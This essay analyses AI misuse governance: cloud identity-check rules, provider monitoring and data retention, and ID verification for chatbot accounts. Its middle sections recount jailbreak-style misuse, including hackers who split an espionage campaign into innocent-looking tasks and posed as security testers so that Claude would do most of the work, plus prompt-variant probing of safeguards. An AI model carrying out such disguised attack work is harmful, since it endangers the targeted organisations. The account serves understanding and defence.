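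If the Singapore firm bought its server from a foreign reseller, the reseller would need a similar program. The American company would have to give the government a copy of the reseller's program within ten days of a request. If the company learned that a reseller was not complying, it would have to act, and it would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem. Without this provision, a hacker could have avoided the system by buying from a careless reseller.

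If the firm rented enough chips to train a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks, the cloud company would have 15 days to report this to the Commerce Department. The report would give the customer's identity, the planned dates, the estimated number of operations, the customer's security practices and any known security breaches in the past four years that had exposed the customer's models. The proposed rule left the technical threshold to be set in a later notice. Biden's order had set an interim figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about five times the total in the example above.

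A cloud company could apply for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that it had a good program for detecting abuse. The program would look for "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents or unusual activity, and respond by monitoring or closing accounts or by calling the police. Officials deciding whether to grant an exemption would also consider whether the company cooperated with investigators and shared information with competitors. Exempt companies would still have to report training runs. The exemption reflected the idea that monitoring behaviour might sometimes work better than checking documents.

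The Secretary of Commerce could also impose "special measures" to ban or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for customers in a country where many people used American servers for hacking. A measure would expire after a year unless the Secretary extended it. Companies that broke the rule could face civil penalties of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

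The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated the annual cost to industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide because the bureau did not know how many firms resold cloud services, and its estimate of the number of firms affected ran from 25 to 1,837. It said it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits.

Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024 and thought complaints were unlikely to stop it. As of December 2026, the government appears to have neither issued a final rule nor formally withdrawn the proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the measure as proposed but not enacted. The section on training runs lost its main basis when Trump revoked Biden's order. The identity checks are based on Trump's own order from 2021, and PRIA's *Continuation of the National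 Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) records that the president extended the related national emergency to April 2027. The government could therefore still revive the identity checks, but cloud companies don't have to perform them in the meantime.

A separate attempt to close the rental gap also failed. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule issued in 2025, effectively restricted some cloud services for Chinese AI developers. The government later rescinded the rule.

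### Objections and replies

The best-known objection to licensing was that it would benefit the companies asking for it. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains influence over its regulator and uses it to keep competitors out. OpenAI and Microsoft already had lawyers, safety teams and expensive models, and they would help define what counted as a safe developer. Start-ups would have to meet standards based on their largest rivals. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Meta had an interest too, since it was releasing open-weight models that licensing might have restricted.

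Supporters replied that licensing would apply only to the largest projects. Altman told the senators that new rules should not hold back small companies or open-source developers. Egan and Heim argued that a customer who could spend $50 million on a training run could afford an identity check. They also argued that the government should bring in outside experts to avoid depending on the industry for advice.

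The threshold should spare smaller developers for the first year or two. But Egan and Heim noted that the computing power used in training was doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, a developer using an eighth of the threshold would reach it in 18 months to three years. Raising the threshold would spare such developers, but more efficient training methods could justify lowering it, because a dangerous model would then need less computing power. A rule written for three or four large developers could therefore eventually cover many smaller firms, and anyone with influence over the regulator could affect when that happened.

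Open models were a harder problem. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in a 2023 essay that a developer cannot guarantee how people will use a general-purpose model, any more than the maker of a computer can. A licence that demanded such a guarantee would in effect ban open release and leave the most powerful models with a few companies and governments. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses. Anderljung and colleagues worried instead that nobody can recall an open model after discovering it is dangerous. Both points are sound, and the choice between them depends on how much harm a freely available model can do. In 2023 there was little evidence on that.

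The cloud rule also raised the small-firm problem. About 99 percent of the telecommunications resellers that the Bureau of Industry and Security counted as possibly affected had fewer than 500 employees. The bureau refused to exempt small firms because hackers could then have switched to them, but it offered to let American resellers adopt their supplier's identification program. Some commenters on an earlier outline of the rule doubted that identity checks would work, because skilled hackers know how to evade them. Others predicted that foreign customers would move to cloud companies outside the United States.

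People abroad were particularly worried about privacy. Allison and Triolo describe a report to the French president that warned about trade secrets and said American reporting rules could "reinforce American dominance" in AI. Three US companies held about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure, and under the proposal the US government could order them to cut off a foreign customer. The rule also relied on the emergency powers that underpin the US sanctions system. Some legal scholars had criticised Trump's broad use of those powers during his first term, and Allison and Triolo thought the cloud rule could revive the concern, depending on how the government enforced it.

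Proponents could answer that the training reports would affect only a handful of foreign companies, and that most of the important ones in allied countries had already agreed to share similar information voluntarily. This did not address the objection to the identity checks, which applied to every foreign customer, however small. Allison and Triolo suggested that developers report to their own governments, which could then exchange selected information. American cloud companies would confirm that a report had been made but would not routinely pass on the details. This arrangement would have eased allies' worries, but it would have taken years to negotiate and had no obvious way to include China.

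### Why ordinary users fell outside

These schemes were aimed at computation on a much larger scale than a banned user would need. For each token, or fragment of a word, that it processes, a language model performs roughly two operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside the model). Generating ten million tokens, enough for thousands of phishing emails, with a model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token would therefore take about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. The training run in the earlier example took five million times as many. The cloud company would also bill the abuser's use to the AI provider, under the provider's name.

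Egan and Heim acknowledged this limit. Their proposal did not cover running models, and they noted that some smaller models already raised concerns about chemical weapons and hacking. A threshold low enough to catch such cases would have overwhelmed the government with reports about harmless customers.

The Commerce Department's proposed identity checks would have reached somewhat further. A foreign hacker who rented an American server to run an open-weight model would have had to prove their identity, though an American renting the same server would have been exempt. The proposal covered only services on which customers can install their own software, which excluded chatbot accounts. Neither scheme would have checked the identity of the Tumbler Ridge shooter, who came back to ChatGPT through a second account.

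## Monitoring of use and the keeping of records, 2024 to 2026

The rules proposed in 2023 and 2024 would have left AI providers to catch most misuse of their models. Since 2024, providers have exposed spies, scammers and propagandists by monitoring use, but nobody outside the companies knows how much misuse they miss. Monitoring works best when providers store conversations, including some that their customers need to keep secret.

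### From a flag to a ban

In April 2026, OpenAI said it searches for possible violations using classifiers, hash-matching tools, blocklists and reasoning models. Hash-matching tools compare a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, such as images of child abuse. Blocklists flag specific items, such as words or web addresses, wherever they appear. Reasoning models can work through a longer exchange before judging it.

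When the software flags something, a trained reviewer reads it with the surrounding conversation and looks at the user's behaviour over time. Suppose someone writes, "I'm going to destroy him on Friday." The reviewer may find that the earlier messages are about a chess tournament and dismiss the flag. If the user had instead named a former colleague and asked when he leaves work, the reviewer would probably escalate the case.

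Few cases get this far. Investigators then assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. OpenAI may ban the user and, if an attack seems imminent, call the police. It says reviewers have limited access to user information and work on secure systems under confidentiality rules.

Some misuse can't be detected from a single message. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Any one version could be an honest question, so the misuse is clear only when the messages are viewed together. OpenAI also looks for patterns that emerge over a long conversation or across several conversations.

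Investigators also link accounts to one another and to evidence from outside the company. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hackers the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. The email address behind at least one account had reportedly also sent phishing messages, a fact OpenAI could not have learned from the chats alone.

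### What the companies have caught

OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Their activities included scams, hacking, covert propaganda and attempts by authoritarian governments to control their populations. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) lists some later cases, including criminals posing as a dating agency or law firms, and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement.

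In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to help develop malicious software, while only 54 had used it to move between computers inside a network they had broken into. The researchers scored each account on the threat the user posed, how much Claude had contributed and the possible damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second, though the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

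### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, which had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded.

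The hackers had built a system that split each attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work, and the hackers stepped in mainly to choose targets and approve important steps. In one case, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a victim's data, and a human spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

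The cover story worked long enough for the attacks to begin, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations "as appropriate" and working with the authorities. Its investigators also used Claude, to analyse the enormous amount of data. Afterwards the company improved its classifiers for hacking and began building systems to detect such campaigns earlier.

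Monitoring ended the group's use of these accounts and led to warnings for some victims. It did not prevent the first break-ins, and the group may have kept its access to some networks, since there were signs that it had passed this access to other teams. Anthropic did not name the victims or report any arrests, and it could not see what the hackers did with other companies' models.

### Cases from 2026

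Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware, and rewrite the malware until the products could not detect it.

In another case, criminals suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a customer's API key, a code that gives a program access to a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Verifying the customer's identity would not have stopped this, because the key belonged to a real company. Cancelling a stolen key also interrupts the customer's own work.

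Only one of the cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 had been on general release for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and investigators may not yet have found what people were doing with it.

In October 2026 OpenAI reported a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, OpenAI rated their severity at 4 and 5 out of 6, and they were the first campaigns it had classed as high-impact. The Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that these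 employees, not ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of the centre's published work. OpenAI banned the accounts, but that could not close the centre.

Attacks are also getting faster. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity* describes a case found by Google in which attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud service and then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details, all in less than six hours. An investigation as long as Anthropic's ten days would have ended after the theft was complete, so providers will increasingly have to let software block or suspend accounts before a person has reviewed the activity.

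### What published cases leave out

Anthropic warns that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse". Companies choose which investigations to publish, and only from among the abusers they caught. Guru and colleagues selected their 832 accounts because each had enough detail to analyse. Anthropic bans millions of accounts a year, so readers can learn little about the rest from even a careful study of a few hundred, and nothing about people who were never caught.

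A growing number of published cases could mean that misuse is increasing, that detection is improving or that companies are more willing to report it. Publishing a success also makes a company look vigilant, while companies have no obvious commercial reason to publish a case that their reviewers dismissed by mistake.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. The study assessed only written policies, so the companies' actual monitoring could be better or worse than their policies promise.

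Outside testers could provide better evidence by opening accounts, imitating known kinds of abuse with the provider's permission, and counting how many of the accounts the provider caught and how long it took. Reading a random sample of ordinary conversations would also help measure common violations, such as spam, but not the rarest and most serious threats, because even a sample of 100,000 users would probably not include a single case.

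### Why most alarms are false

Serious threats are also hard to pick out of the flagged conversations because they are so rare. As an invented example, suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and that one in a million, or 1,200 people, is planning an act of violence. The provider's software flags 90 percent of them, or 1,080, but it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, or about 1.2 million people. Only about one flagged user in 1,100 is planning violence.

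Now suppose that skilled human reviewers clear 95 percent of the false flags and keep 90 percent of the true ones.

| | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,200 | About 1.2 billion |
| Flagged by software | 1,080 | About 1.2 million |
| Still suspected after human review | 972 | About 60,000 |

After two rounds of checking, about 98 percent of the remaining suspects are harmless, so banning them all would remove more than 60 harmless users for each dangerous one. The provider has also missed 228 dangerous people, because the software never flagged 120 of them and a reviewer cleared the other 108.

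The workload depends on how often the flags arrive. At five minutes each, 1.2 million flags take 100,000 hours to read, or about a year's work for 55 people. If that many came in every week, the company would need nearly 2,900 reviewers.

Reducing false alarms would help far more than catching the last few dangerous users. Flagging all 1,200 dangerous users at the same false alarm rate would add only 108 true cases to the final list. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.001 percent would reduce the number of innocent people on the list from 60,000 to 600, and most people still on the list would be dangerous. But providers usually cut false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before they flag someone, which could miss some people who plan an attack but write down little of the plan.

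Hacking campaigns are easier to detect than plans for violence. The spies who used Anthropic's model sent thousands of requests, faster than any human could, and left a long record for investigators to examine. A person planning violence may leave only a few ambiguous sentences, so a company that is good at catching hackers can still be poor at recognising a future attacker.

### How long providers keep conversations

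Without stored records, a provider can still run a classifier on each exchange as it happens, but it cannot go back and look for a pattern. Providers have settled on different periods for data retention, and Ansari gives those for OpenAI's and Google's business services:

| Service | How long the provider keeps prompts and outputs for safety checks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 30 days by default; customers can get approval to have their content left out of the logs, or arrange zero data retention |
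| Google's Vertex AI | 90 days as standard, or 60 days for certain designated models |
| Earlier Claude models, for businesses with zero data retention | Not stored after answering |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 30 days, with no zero data retention option |

Consumers usually have fewer choices. According to Magic Mirror Security's *Claude AI FAQs*, Anthropic keeps consumer chats for about 30 days, or for up to five years if the user lets the company train models on them.

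The rule for Fable and Mythos took effect on June 9, 2026, and sharply changed the terms for businesses that had been promised that Anthropic would store nothing. It applies on every platform that offers the models, and Anthropic intends to extend it to future models of similar or greater ability. The company argues that more capable models can do more harm, and that campaigns such as espionage and extortion can be detected only by looking across many requests. Customers who reject the rule can keep using the earlier models on their old terms.

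If an operation used a stolen key for three weeks and the provider noticed on the last day, 30 days of records would cover all of it. But if a group spread its work over three months, two-thirds of the evidence would be gone by the end, except for anything the software had flagged earlier. Anthropic keeps flagged material for longer than 30 days, as well as anything the law requires it to keep.

Those exceptions worried some customers. In *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a discussion lebovic started on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter objected to a promise to delete data "in almost all cases", which seemed to let the company keep data for as long as it liked. The commenter added that a coding agent's traffic can include nearly all of a company's source code. Anthropic describes the exceptions as rare, but their frequency depends partly on its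 false alarm rate, which it has not published.

Courts can also make companies keep records for longer. In May 2025 a US judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September and did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

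### Lawyers, hospitals and other confidential users

Some customers have a duty to keep other people's information confidential. A criminal defence lawyer might ask a model to summarise a client's account of an assault, and a hospital might use one to review the records of patients who took overdoses. These uses are legitimate but involve the kind of language that safety software is designed to flag. An employee of the provider might then read what the client told the lawyer, and a court might order the provider to hand it over.

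Storage for 30 days doesn't automatically breach a professional's duties. Law firms and hospitals already keep confidential material with email and cloud companies, often for years, under contracts that limit who may see it. An AI provider, however, keeps the material specifically to check for wrongdoing, and a client who learns this may reasonably be less candid.

Exemptions help these users, but they favour customers with bargaining power. A hospital group with a legal department can apply for special terms and negotiate them, while a doctor working alone may not know they exist. Exemptions also attract abusers, since a front company with zero data retention leaves investigators much less to find. Providers therefore need to know their exempt customers particularly well.

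Anthropic's rule treats large and small customers alike, but it puts Anthropic at a commercial disadvantage. If a rival offers an equally capable model with zero data retention, law firms and hospitals have a reason to switch, and so do people who want to use it for spying. A provider can therefore gain business by monitoring less. A legal minimum for record-keeping that applied to all providers would remove that advantage, but it would also rule out services that store nothing, which some honest users need.

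Technical safeguards can reduce the intrusion. By default, Anthropic's employees cannot read the conversations it keeps under the new rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Eligible organisations can also hold their own encryption keys and see records of access.

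Providers can also learn about misuse without reading individual chats. In 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which a model summarises conversations without identifying details and groups similar ones, so analysts see the groups rather than the messages. Anthropic used it to find networks of accounts producing spam, even though each conversation looked harmless. To ban anyone, however, the company has to link a group back to particular accounts. If it had kept only the summaries, a reviewer would have to judge people on a model's description of what they wrote.

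Another option is to store the records somewhere the AI provider does not control. According to Anthropic's help page, data from customers on Amazon Bedrock stays within AWS, and data from Google's platform stays with Google. But in a June 2026 notice quoted on Hacker News, AWS told customers that their data would leave its "data and security boundary" once they accepted retention. This discrepancy is serious for a hospital deciding whether it may use the model.

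Customers can also keep their own records. Ansari notes that Vertex AI can write requests and responses to a database table the customer owns. An honest hospital could then consult the table if an employee misused the model. The table is little use when the customer is the abuser, because the customer could delete it.

Confidential computing may eventually offer a better compromise. It runs software in a sealed part of a chip and lets outsiders verify which program is running. A provider could run its misuse classifier there and release a conversation only if the classifier flagged it, though false alarms would still expose innocent people's conversations. Ansari found that the hardware exists but that none of the four large providers studied offered it through their ordinary model services. Ansari estimated that adding it would take two or three years.

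### Warnings between companies

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abusers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. The company's October 2025 report described a returning propaganda operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write instructions for other companies' video generators. OpenAI could see the instructions and another provider could see the videos, but neither could see the whole operation.

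Companies mostly deal with this by publishing their findings and warning others privately. Anthropic regularly gives industry and government partners technical indicators, such as internet addresses linked to an attack, and descriptions of the attackers' methods. OpenAI also shares findings with other companies. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities.

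A shared list of banned customers would stop a person banned from ChatGPT from moving to Claude, at least under the same name. It would also make every mistaken ban more harmful. If other providers had automatically copied the bans that Anthropic later overturned on appeal, each affected user could have lost access to most of the best models at once, and would have had to persuade several companies to let them back in.

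US banks already use a similar system. ChexSystems, a private company, collects reports on customers whose accounts banks closed for reasons such as unpaid overdrafts or suspected fraud, and many banks consult it before opening an account. Federal law gives people the right to see their file and dispute errors, and entries generally expire after five years. A blacklist for AI users would need at least these protections. AI providers would also have to consider competition law, because rivals who agree to refuse the same customers can be accused of an illegal boycott.

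Sharing indicators is less dangerous, because each company can investigate before it acts. But investigations cost money, and a provider warned about a $20-a-month subscriber may find it cheaper to close the account without investigating, which is also why banks drop money-transfer shops.

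## Identity checks on ordinary AI accounts, 2025 and 2026

A warning from OpenAI about a banned customer helps Anthropic only if Anthropic can recognise that person. Until 2025 neither company knew who most of its users were, because an email address or phone number was usually enough to open an account. Both now ask some users for a passport or driving licence and a selfie. These checks can expose a banned person who comes back, but only if that person showed a document both times. They also leave copies of users' documents with an outside company, and they have shut out some users who say they broke no rule.

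### From email addresses to passports

OpenAI started with software developers, introducing a check in April 2025 that API customers had to pass before using its most advanced models. It explained that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*. Each identity document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI already used Persona, an identity-checking company in San Francisco, to screen new users against sanctions lists, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) notes.

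Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggested that OpenAI also wanted to keep out developers from hostile countries, stop rivals from copying its models, and identify users whose dangerous prompts got past its safeguards.

The limit has since become stricter. As of October 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* allows a person to verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify several may lose access.

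Some ChatGPT users also have to verify themselves. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes software that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. Adults it misclassifies have to prove their age to remove the resulting restrictions. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese commentary, reports that in June 2026 a developer posted a screenshot of ChatGPT asking for an identity document and a live video selfie. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* confirms that the company occasionally makes such requests and grants no exceptions.

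Anthropic began checking some Claude users' identities in April 2026, as reported in TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'*. It then added the practice to a privacy policy that took effect on July 8. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says the changes apply only to consumer accounts. Business customers have separate terms, but Anthropic has begun to verify some businesses too.

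In 2025, people could still use Gemini with a Google account, xAI's Grok with an X account and Meta AI with a Facebook or Instagram account, none of which normally required an identity document. Google began estimating the ages of its American users that year, and users it judged to be minors could prove they were adults with an ID or a selfie.

### A check from start to finish

The current version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires users who are asked to verify their identity to use a physical document. Scans and driving licences stored on a phone are not accepted. The prompt takes users to Persona, where they select the country that issued the document, photograph the document and take a live selfie.

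These checks generally work the same way. Software reads the text on the passport and looks for signs of tampering. It tests whether the selfie shows a living person or a photograph held up to the camera, sometimes by asking the user to blink or turn their head. It then converts the faces in the selfie and passport into lists of numbers, called templates, and compares them. If the templates are similar enough, the user passes.

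OpenAI's procedure is much the same, but the two companies differ in what happens around it:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a check | Requests for certain products, models or programmes | Use of certain capabilities, routine "platform integrity checks", other safety or legal reasons |
| What businesses provide | Official name, address and activities or planned use; registration or tax number and documents if requested | Legal name, address and registration number, plus the applicant's ID |
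| Accounts per person | One account or organisation | No stated limit |
| What happens after a failure | The user keeps existing access; staff cannot override the result | The user gets several attempts, then can contact the company |

Anthropic is the legal "data controller", meaning it decides how the personal data is used and how long to keep it. Persona collects and stores the images. Anthropic's staff can open them on Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it does not copy them or train models on them.

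The help page gives no deletion date, and CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* found that the privacy policy sets no specific period for keeping documents, selfies or face templates. In the April version of *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic promised that Persona would delete the data within limits Anthropic had set, but did not disclose those limits. The current version drops that sentence. By contrast, the gaming platform Roblox, which also uses Persona, says it deletes images immediately, according to The State of AI's *Anthropic Wants Some Claude Users to Prove Who They Are* (2026).

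A provider can recognise a passport it has seen before without keeping a picture of it. It could put the passport number through a mathematical function that uses a secret key, and store only the result. The same number would always produce the same result, but a thief without the key could not work backwards to the number. This method fails when someone renews a passport or shows a driving licence the second time, which gives providers a reason to keep names, birth dates or faces as well.

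### Showing a passport to keep an account

An Anthropic spokesperson described the July policy as a way for a small group of flagged users to appeal before losing their accounts, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The help page allows broader use, including for routine checks and access to particular capabilities.

If Anthropic thinks an account belongs to a child, or that one person is running 50 accounts, an adult's passport and matching selfie are useful evidence. They are much less useful if the company suspects the user of writing malware, because a criminal may have a valid passport.

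It is also unclear how voluntary the check is. In PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, the technology lawyer Tanya Chib notes that the policy refers to users who "choose" to verify but does not explain what happens to those who refuse. Under European law, consent is valid only if people can refuse without negative consequences. Anthropic's policy also lists other legal grounds for preventing fraud and abuse, such as its legitimate interests, so Anthropic may not be relying on consent alone.

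Some users say verifying their identity got them banned. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes complaints from people who uploaded Russian passports and were banned immediately. One was a paying customer living in New Zealand on a four-year visa. Another, in Georgia, received a letter saying that automated systems had found many signs of a violation and that staff had confirmed them, but the letter did not name the violation.

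Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic's rules also exclude companies registered there, their employees abroad, and companies under Russian control. The rules do not exclude Russian citizens as such. Anthropic may have treated a passport as evidence of where someone lives, which would have punished people for answering truthfully. But the people who complained may have had something else in common, such as past use from Russia, and some users with Chinese passports passed the check even though Claude is not available in China either. Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published the complaints.

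### What a name adds to a ban

Identity verification helps most when a banned person has already shown an identity document. If that person opens a second account and has to verify again, the provider can compare the two records. But most banned accounts were never verified, so the provider usually has no earlier record to compare. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had two ChatGPT accounts, and a document check would have linked them only if OpenAI had applied it to both.

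Comparing new users' faces with those of banned users would catch someone who used a different document, but it would also wrongly flag some honest users. Suppose a provider holds the faces of one million banned users and its software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. An honest new user would have a 63 percent chance of matching at least one banned user. With one error in a billion comparisons, that chance falls to 0.1 percent, but a provider that checked ten million new users would still wrongly match about 10,000 of them.

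If an account has a verified name, investigators may not need subpoenas to trace an internet address, but the name does not prove who was using the account. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, told IT Brew that criminals can hijack a verified user's login, and that companies also need to watch for abnormal behaviour.

Identity checks also make it more expensive to return after a ban, but nobody outside the industry knows by how much. A replacement account may cost far less than the $200 assumed in the earlier ban-cost example. In 2024 the news site 404 Media bought a convincing image of a fake ID for $15 and used it to pass the identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange. Requiring a live selfie makes this harder, but an abuser can pay a stranger to verify an account.

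Identity verification cannot reveal what someone intends to do. A person planning a first attack under their own name will pass, as will a spy whose government supplies genuine documents. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* lists deterrence among the expected benefits. That seems plausible for people who fear being caught, but OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have published no figures on how many returning abusers their checks have stopped.

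### Real names in China and South Korea

China has required real identities online for much longer. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires companies to identify people who use messaging services or publish information, and to refuse service to anyone who won't identify themselves. In January 2023, separate rules extended this to software that generates text, images, audio or video. Providers must verify users, for example by mobile or national ID number, before letting them publish.

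People commonly sign up for Chinese chatbots with a mobile number. Telephone companies check the ID of anyone who buys a number and, since December 2019, have also scanned the buyer's face. Police can therefore trace a chatbot account to a person even if the AI company never sees an ID.

There is little good evidence on whether identity checks prevent misuse. Chinese police reported solving 437,000 cases of telephone and online fraud in 2023, years after phone registration became compulsory. Many gangs work from abroad or use SIM cards registered to other people. Fraud might have been even more common without registration, so the figure shows only that criminals can get around it.

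A study of video games offers a more careful test. In 2019 China limited how long children could play and enforced the limit through real-name registration. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, David Zendle and colleagues analysed about seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had fallen. However, their data did not separate children from adults and covered only part of the industry.

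South Korea introduced a similar rule in 2007, requiring large websites to verify people's identities before letting them post comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, finding no clear evidence that illegal posts had decreased and noting that users had moved to foreign sites. People who want to avoid an AI provider's checks can also switch to a foreign service, although abusive comments are a different problem from AI-assisted hacking.

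### Leaks and legal demands

A collection of identity documents is valuable to thieves because people can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password, and replacing a passport takes time and money. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that hackers had attacked a customer service contractor and might have seen the ID photos of about 70,000 users. Many of those users had sent their documents to appeal against a decision about their age, much as flagged Claude users may now send theirs to keep an account.

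Companies have broken promises to delete identity data before. Tea, an app on which women warn each other about men they have dated, told users it would delete their verification photos. In July 2025 intruders got hold of about 13,000 selfies and identity documents that were still in an old storage system. Specialist verification vendors have also made security mistakes. In 2024, 404 Media reported that AU10TIX, which verified users for companies including X and TikTok, had left administrator login details exposed for more than a year.

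The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that about 2,500 of Persona's files were accessible on a server authorised for US government use. Nobody has fully explained what the files contained. This security problem does not show that Persona gave users' documents to the government, but it is a reason to ask which of Persona's systems hold those documents.

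Governments can also demand the data openly. Anthropic's promise not to share identity data has an exception for valid legal orders, and in October 2025 Forbes reported the first known US warrant requiring OpenAI to hand over details of a user who had typed particular prompts. If that user had verified their identity, OpenAI's response could have included their passport details. Access to such data helps police solve more cases, but it would also help an authoritarian government find a dissident.

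The risk is greatest for people who ask sensitive questions. Someone might ask a chatbot about leaving a violent husband or treating an addiction because it feels more private than asking a doctor. PPC Land notes that Anthropic separates flagged content from the user's ID but can reconnect them to enforce its rules. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell by more than a fifth after the June 2013 revelations about US internet surveillance. Those readers feared government spying rather than a company's identity check, but the result suggests that people avoid lawful subjects when they think someone can identify them.

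### People whom the checks exclude

The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people, many of them children, have no official proof of identity. Others have only an expired document, a temporary paper ID or a digital driving licence, all of which OpenAI and Anthropic refuse. A traveller whose passport has been stolen may therefore have to wait for a new one.

Small mistakes can also be hard to undo. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer describes submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account under an English name. The check failed, and the programmer could not try again with a passport. Another developer, ryanlldridge, submitted a screen capture and was also unable to retry. A bank clerk could correct honest mistakes like these in minutes. Another user asked in *Organization Verification Policy* whether OpenAI accepted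 Russian documents from people living elsewhere. These are individual complaints, and users who pass the check have little reason to post.

OpenAI limits the harm from verification errors by letting organisations that fail keep their existing access, so they lose only the products that require verification. If a provider required every user to verify, the same errors would lock users out completely.

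### Proving less than a full identity

A provider doesn't strictly need a banned person's name to keep them out. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which would let someone prove they are a real person without revealing who they are. A trusted issuer, such as a government office, would check each person once and give them a single credential containing a secret number *s*, stored on their phone.

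When the person opened an account, the phone would prove that it held a valid credential without disclosing *s*. It would also calculate a pseudonym,

*n* = *f*(*s*, provider),

where *f* is a function that nobody can practically reverse. The same person would always have the same pseudonym at OpenAI, so a ban on it would also cover any new account. At Anthropic the pseudonym would be different, and the two companies could not compare their records to follow the person around.

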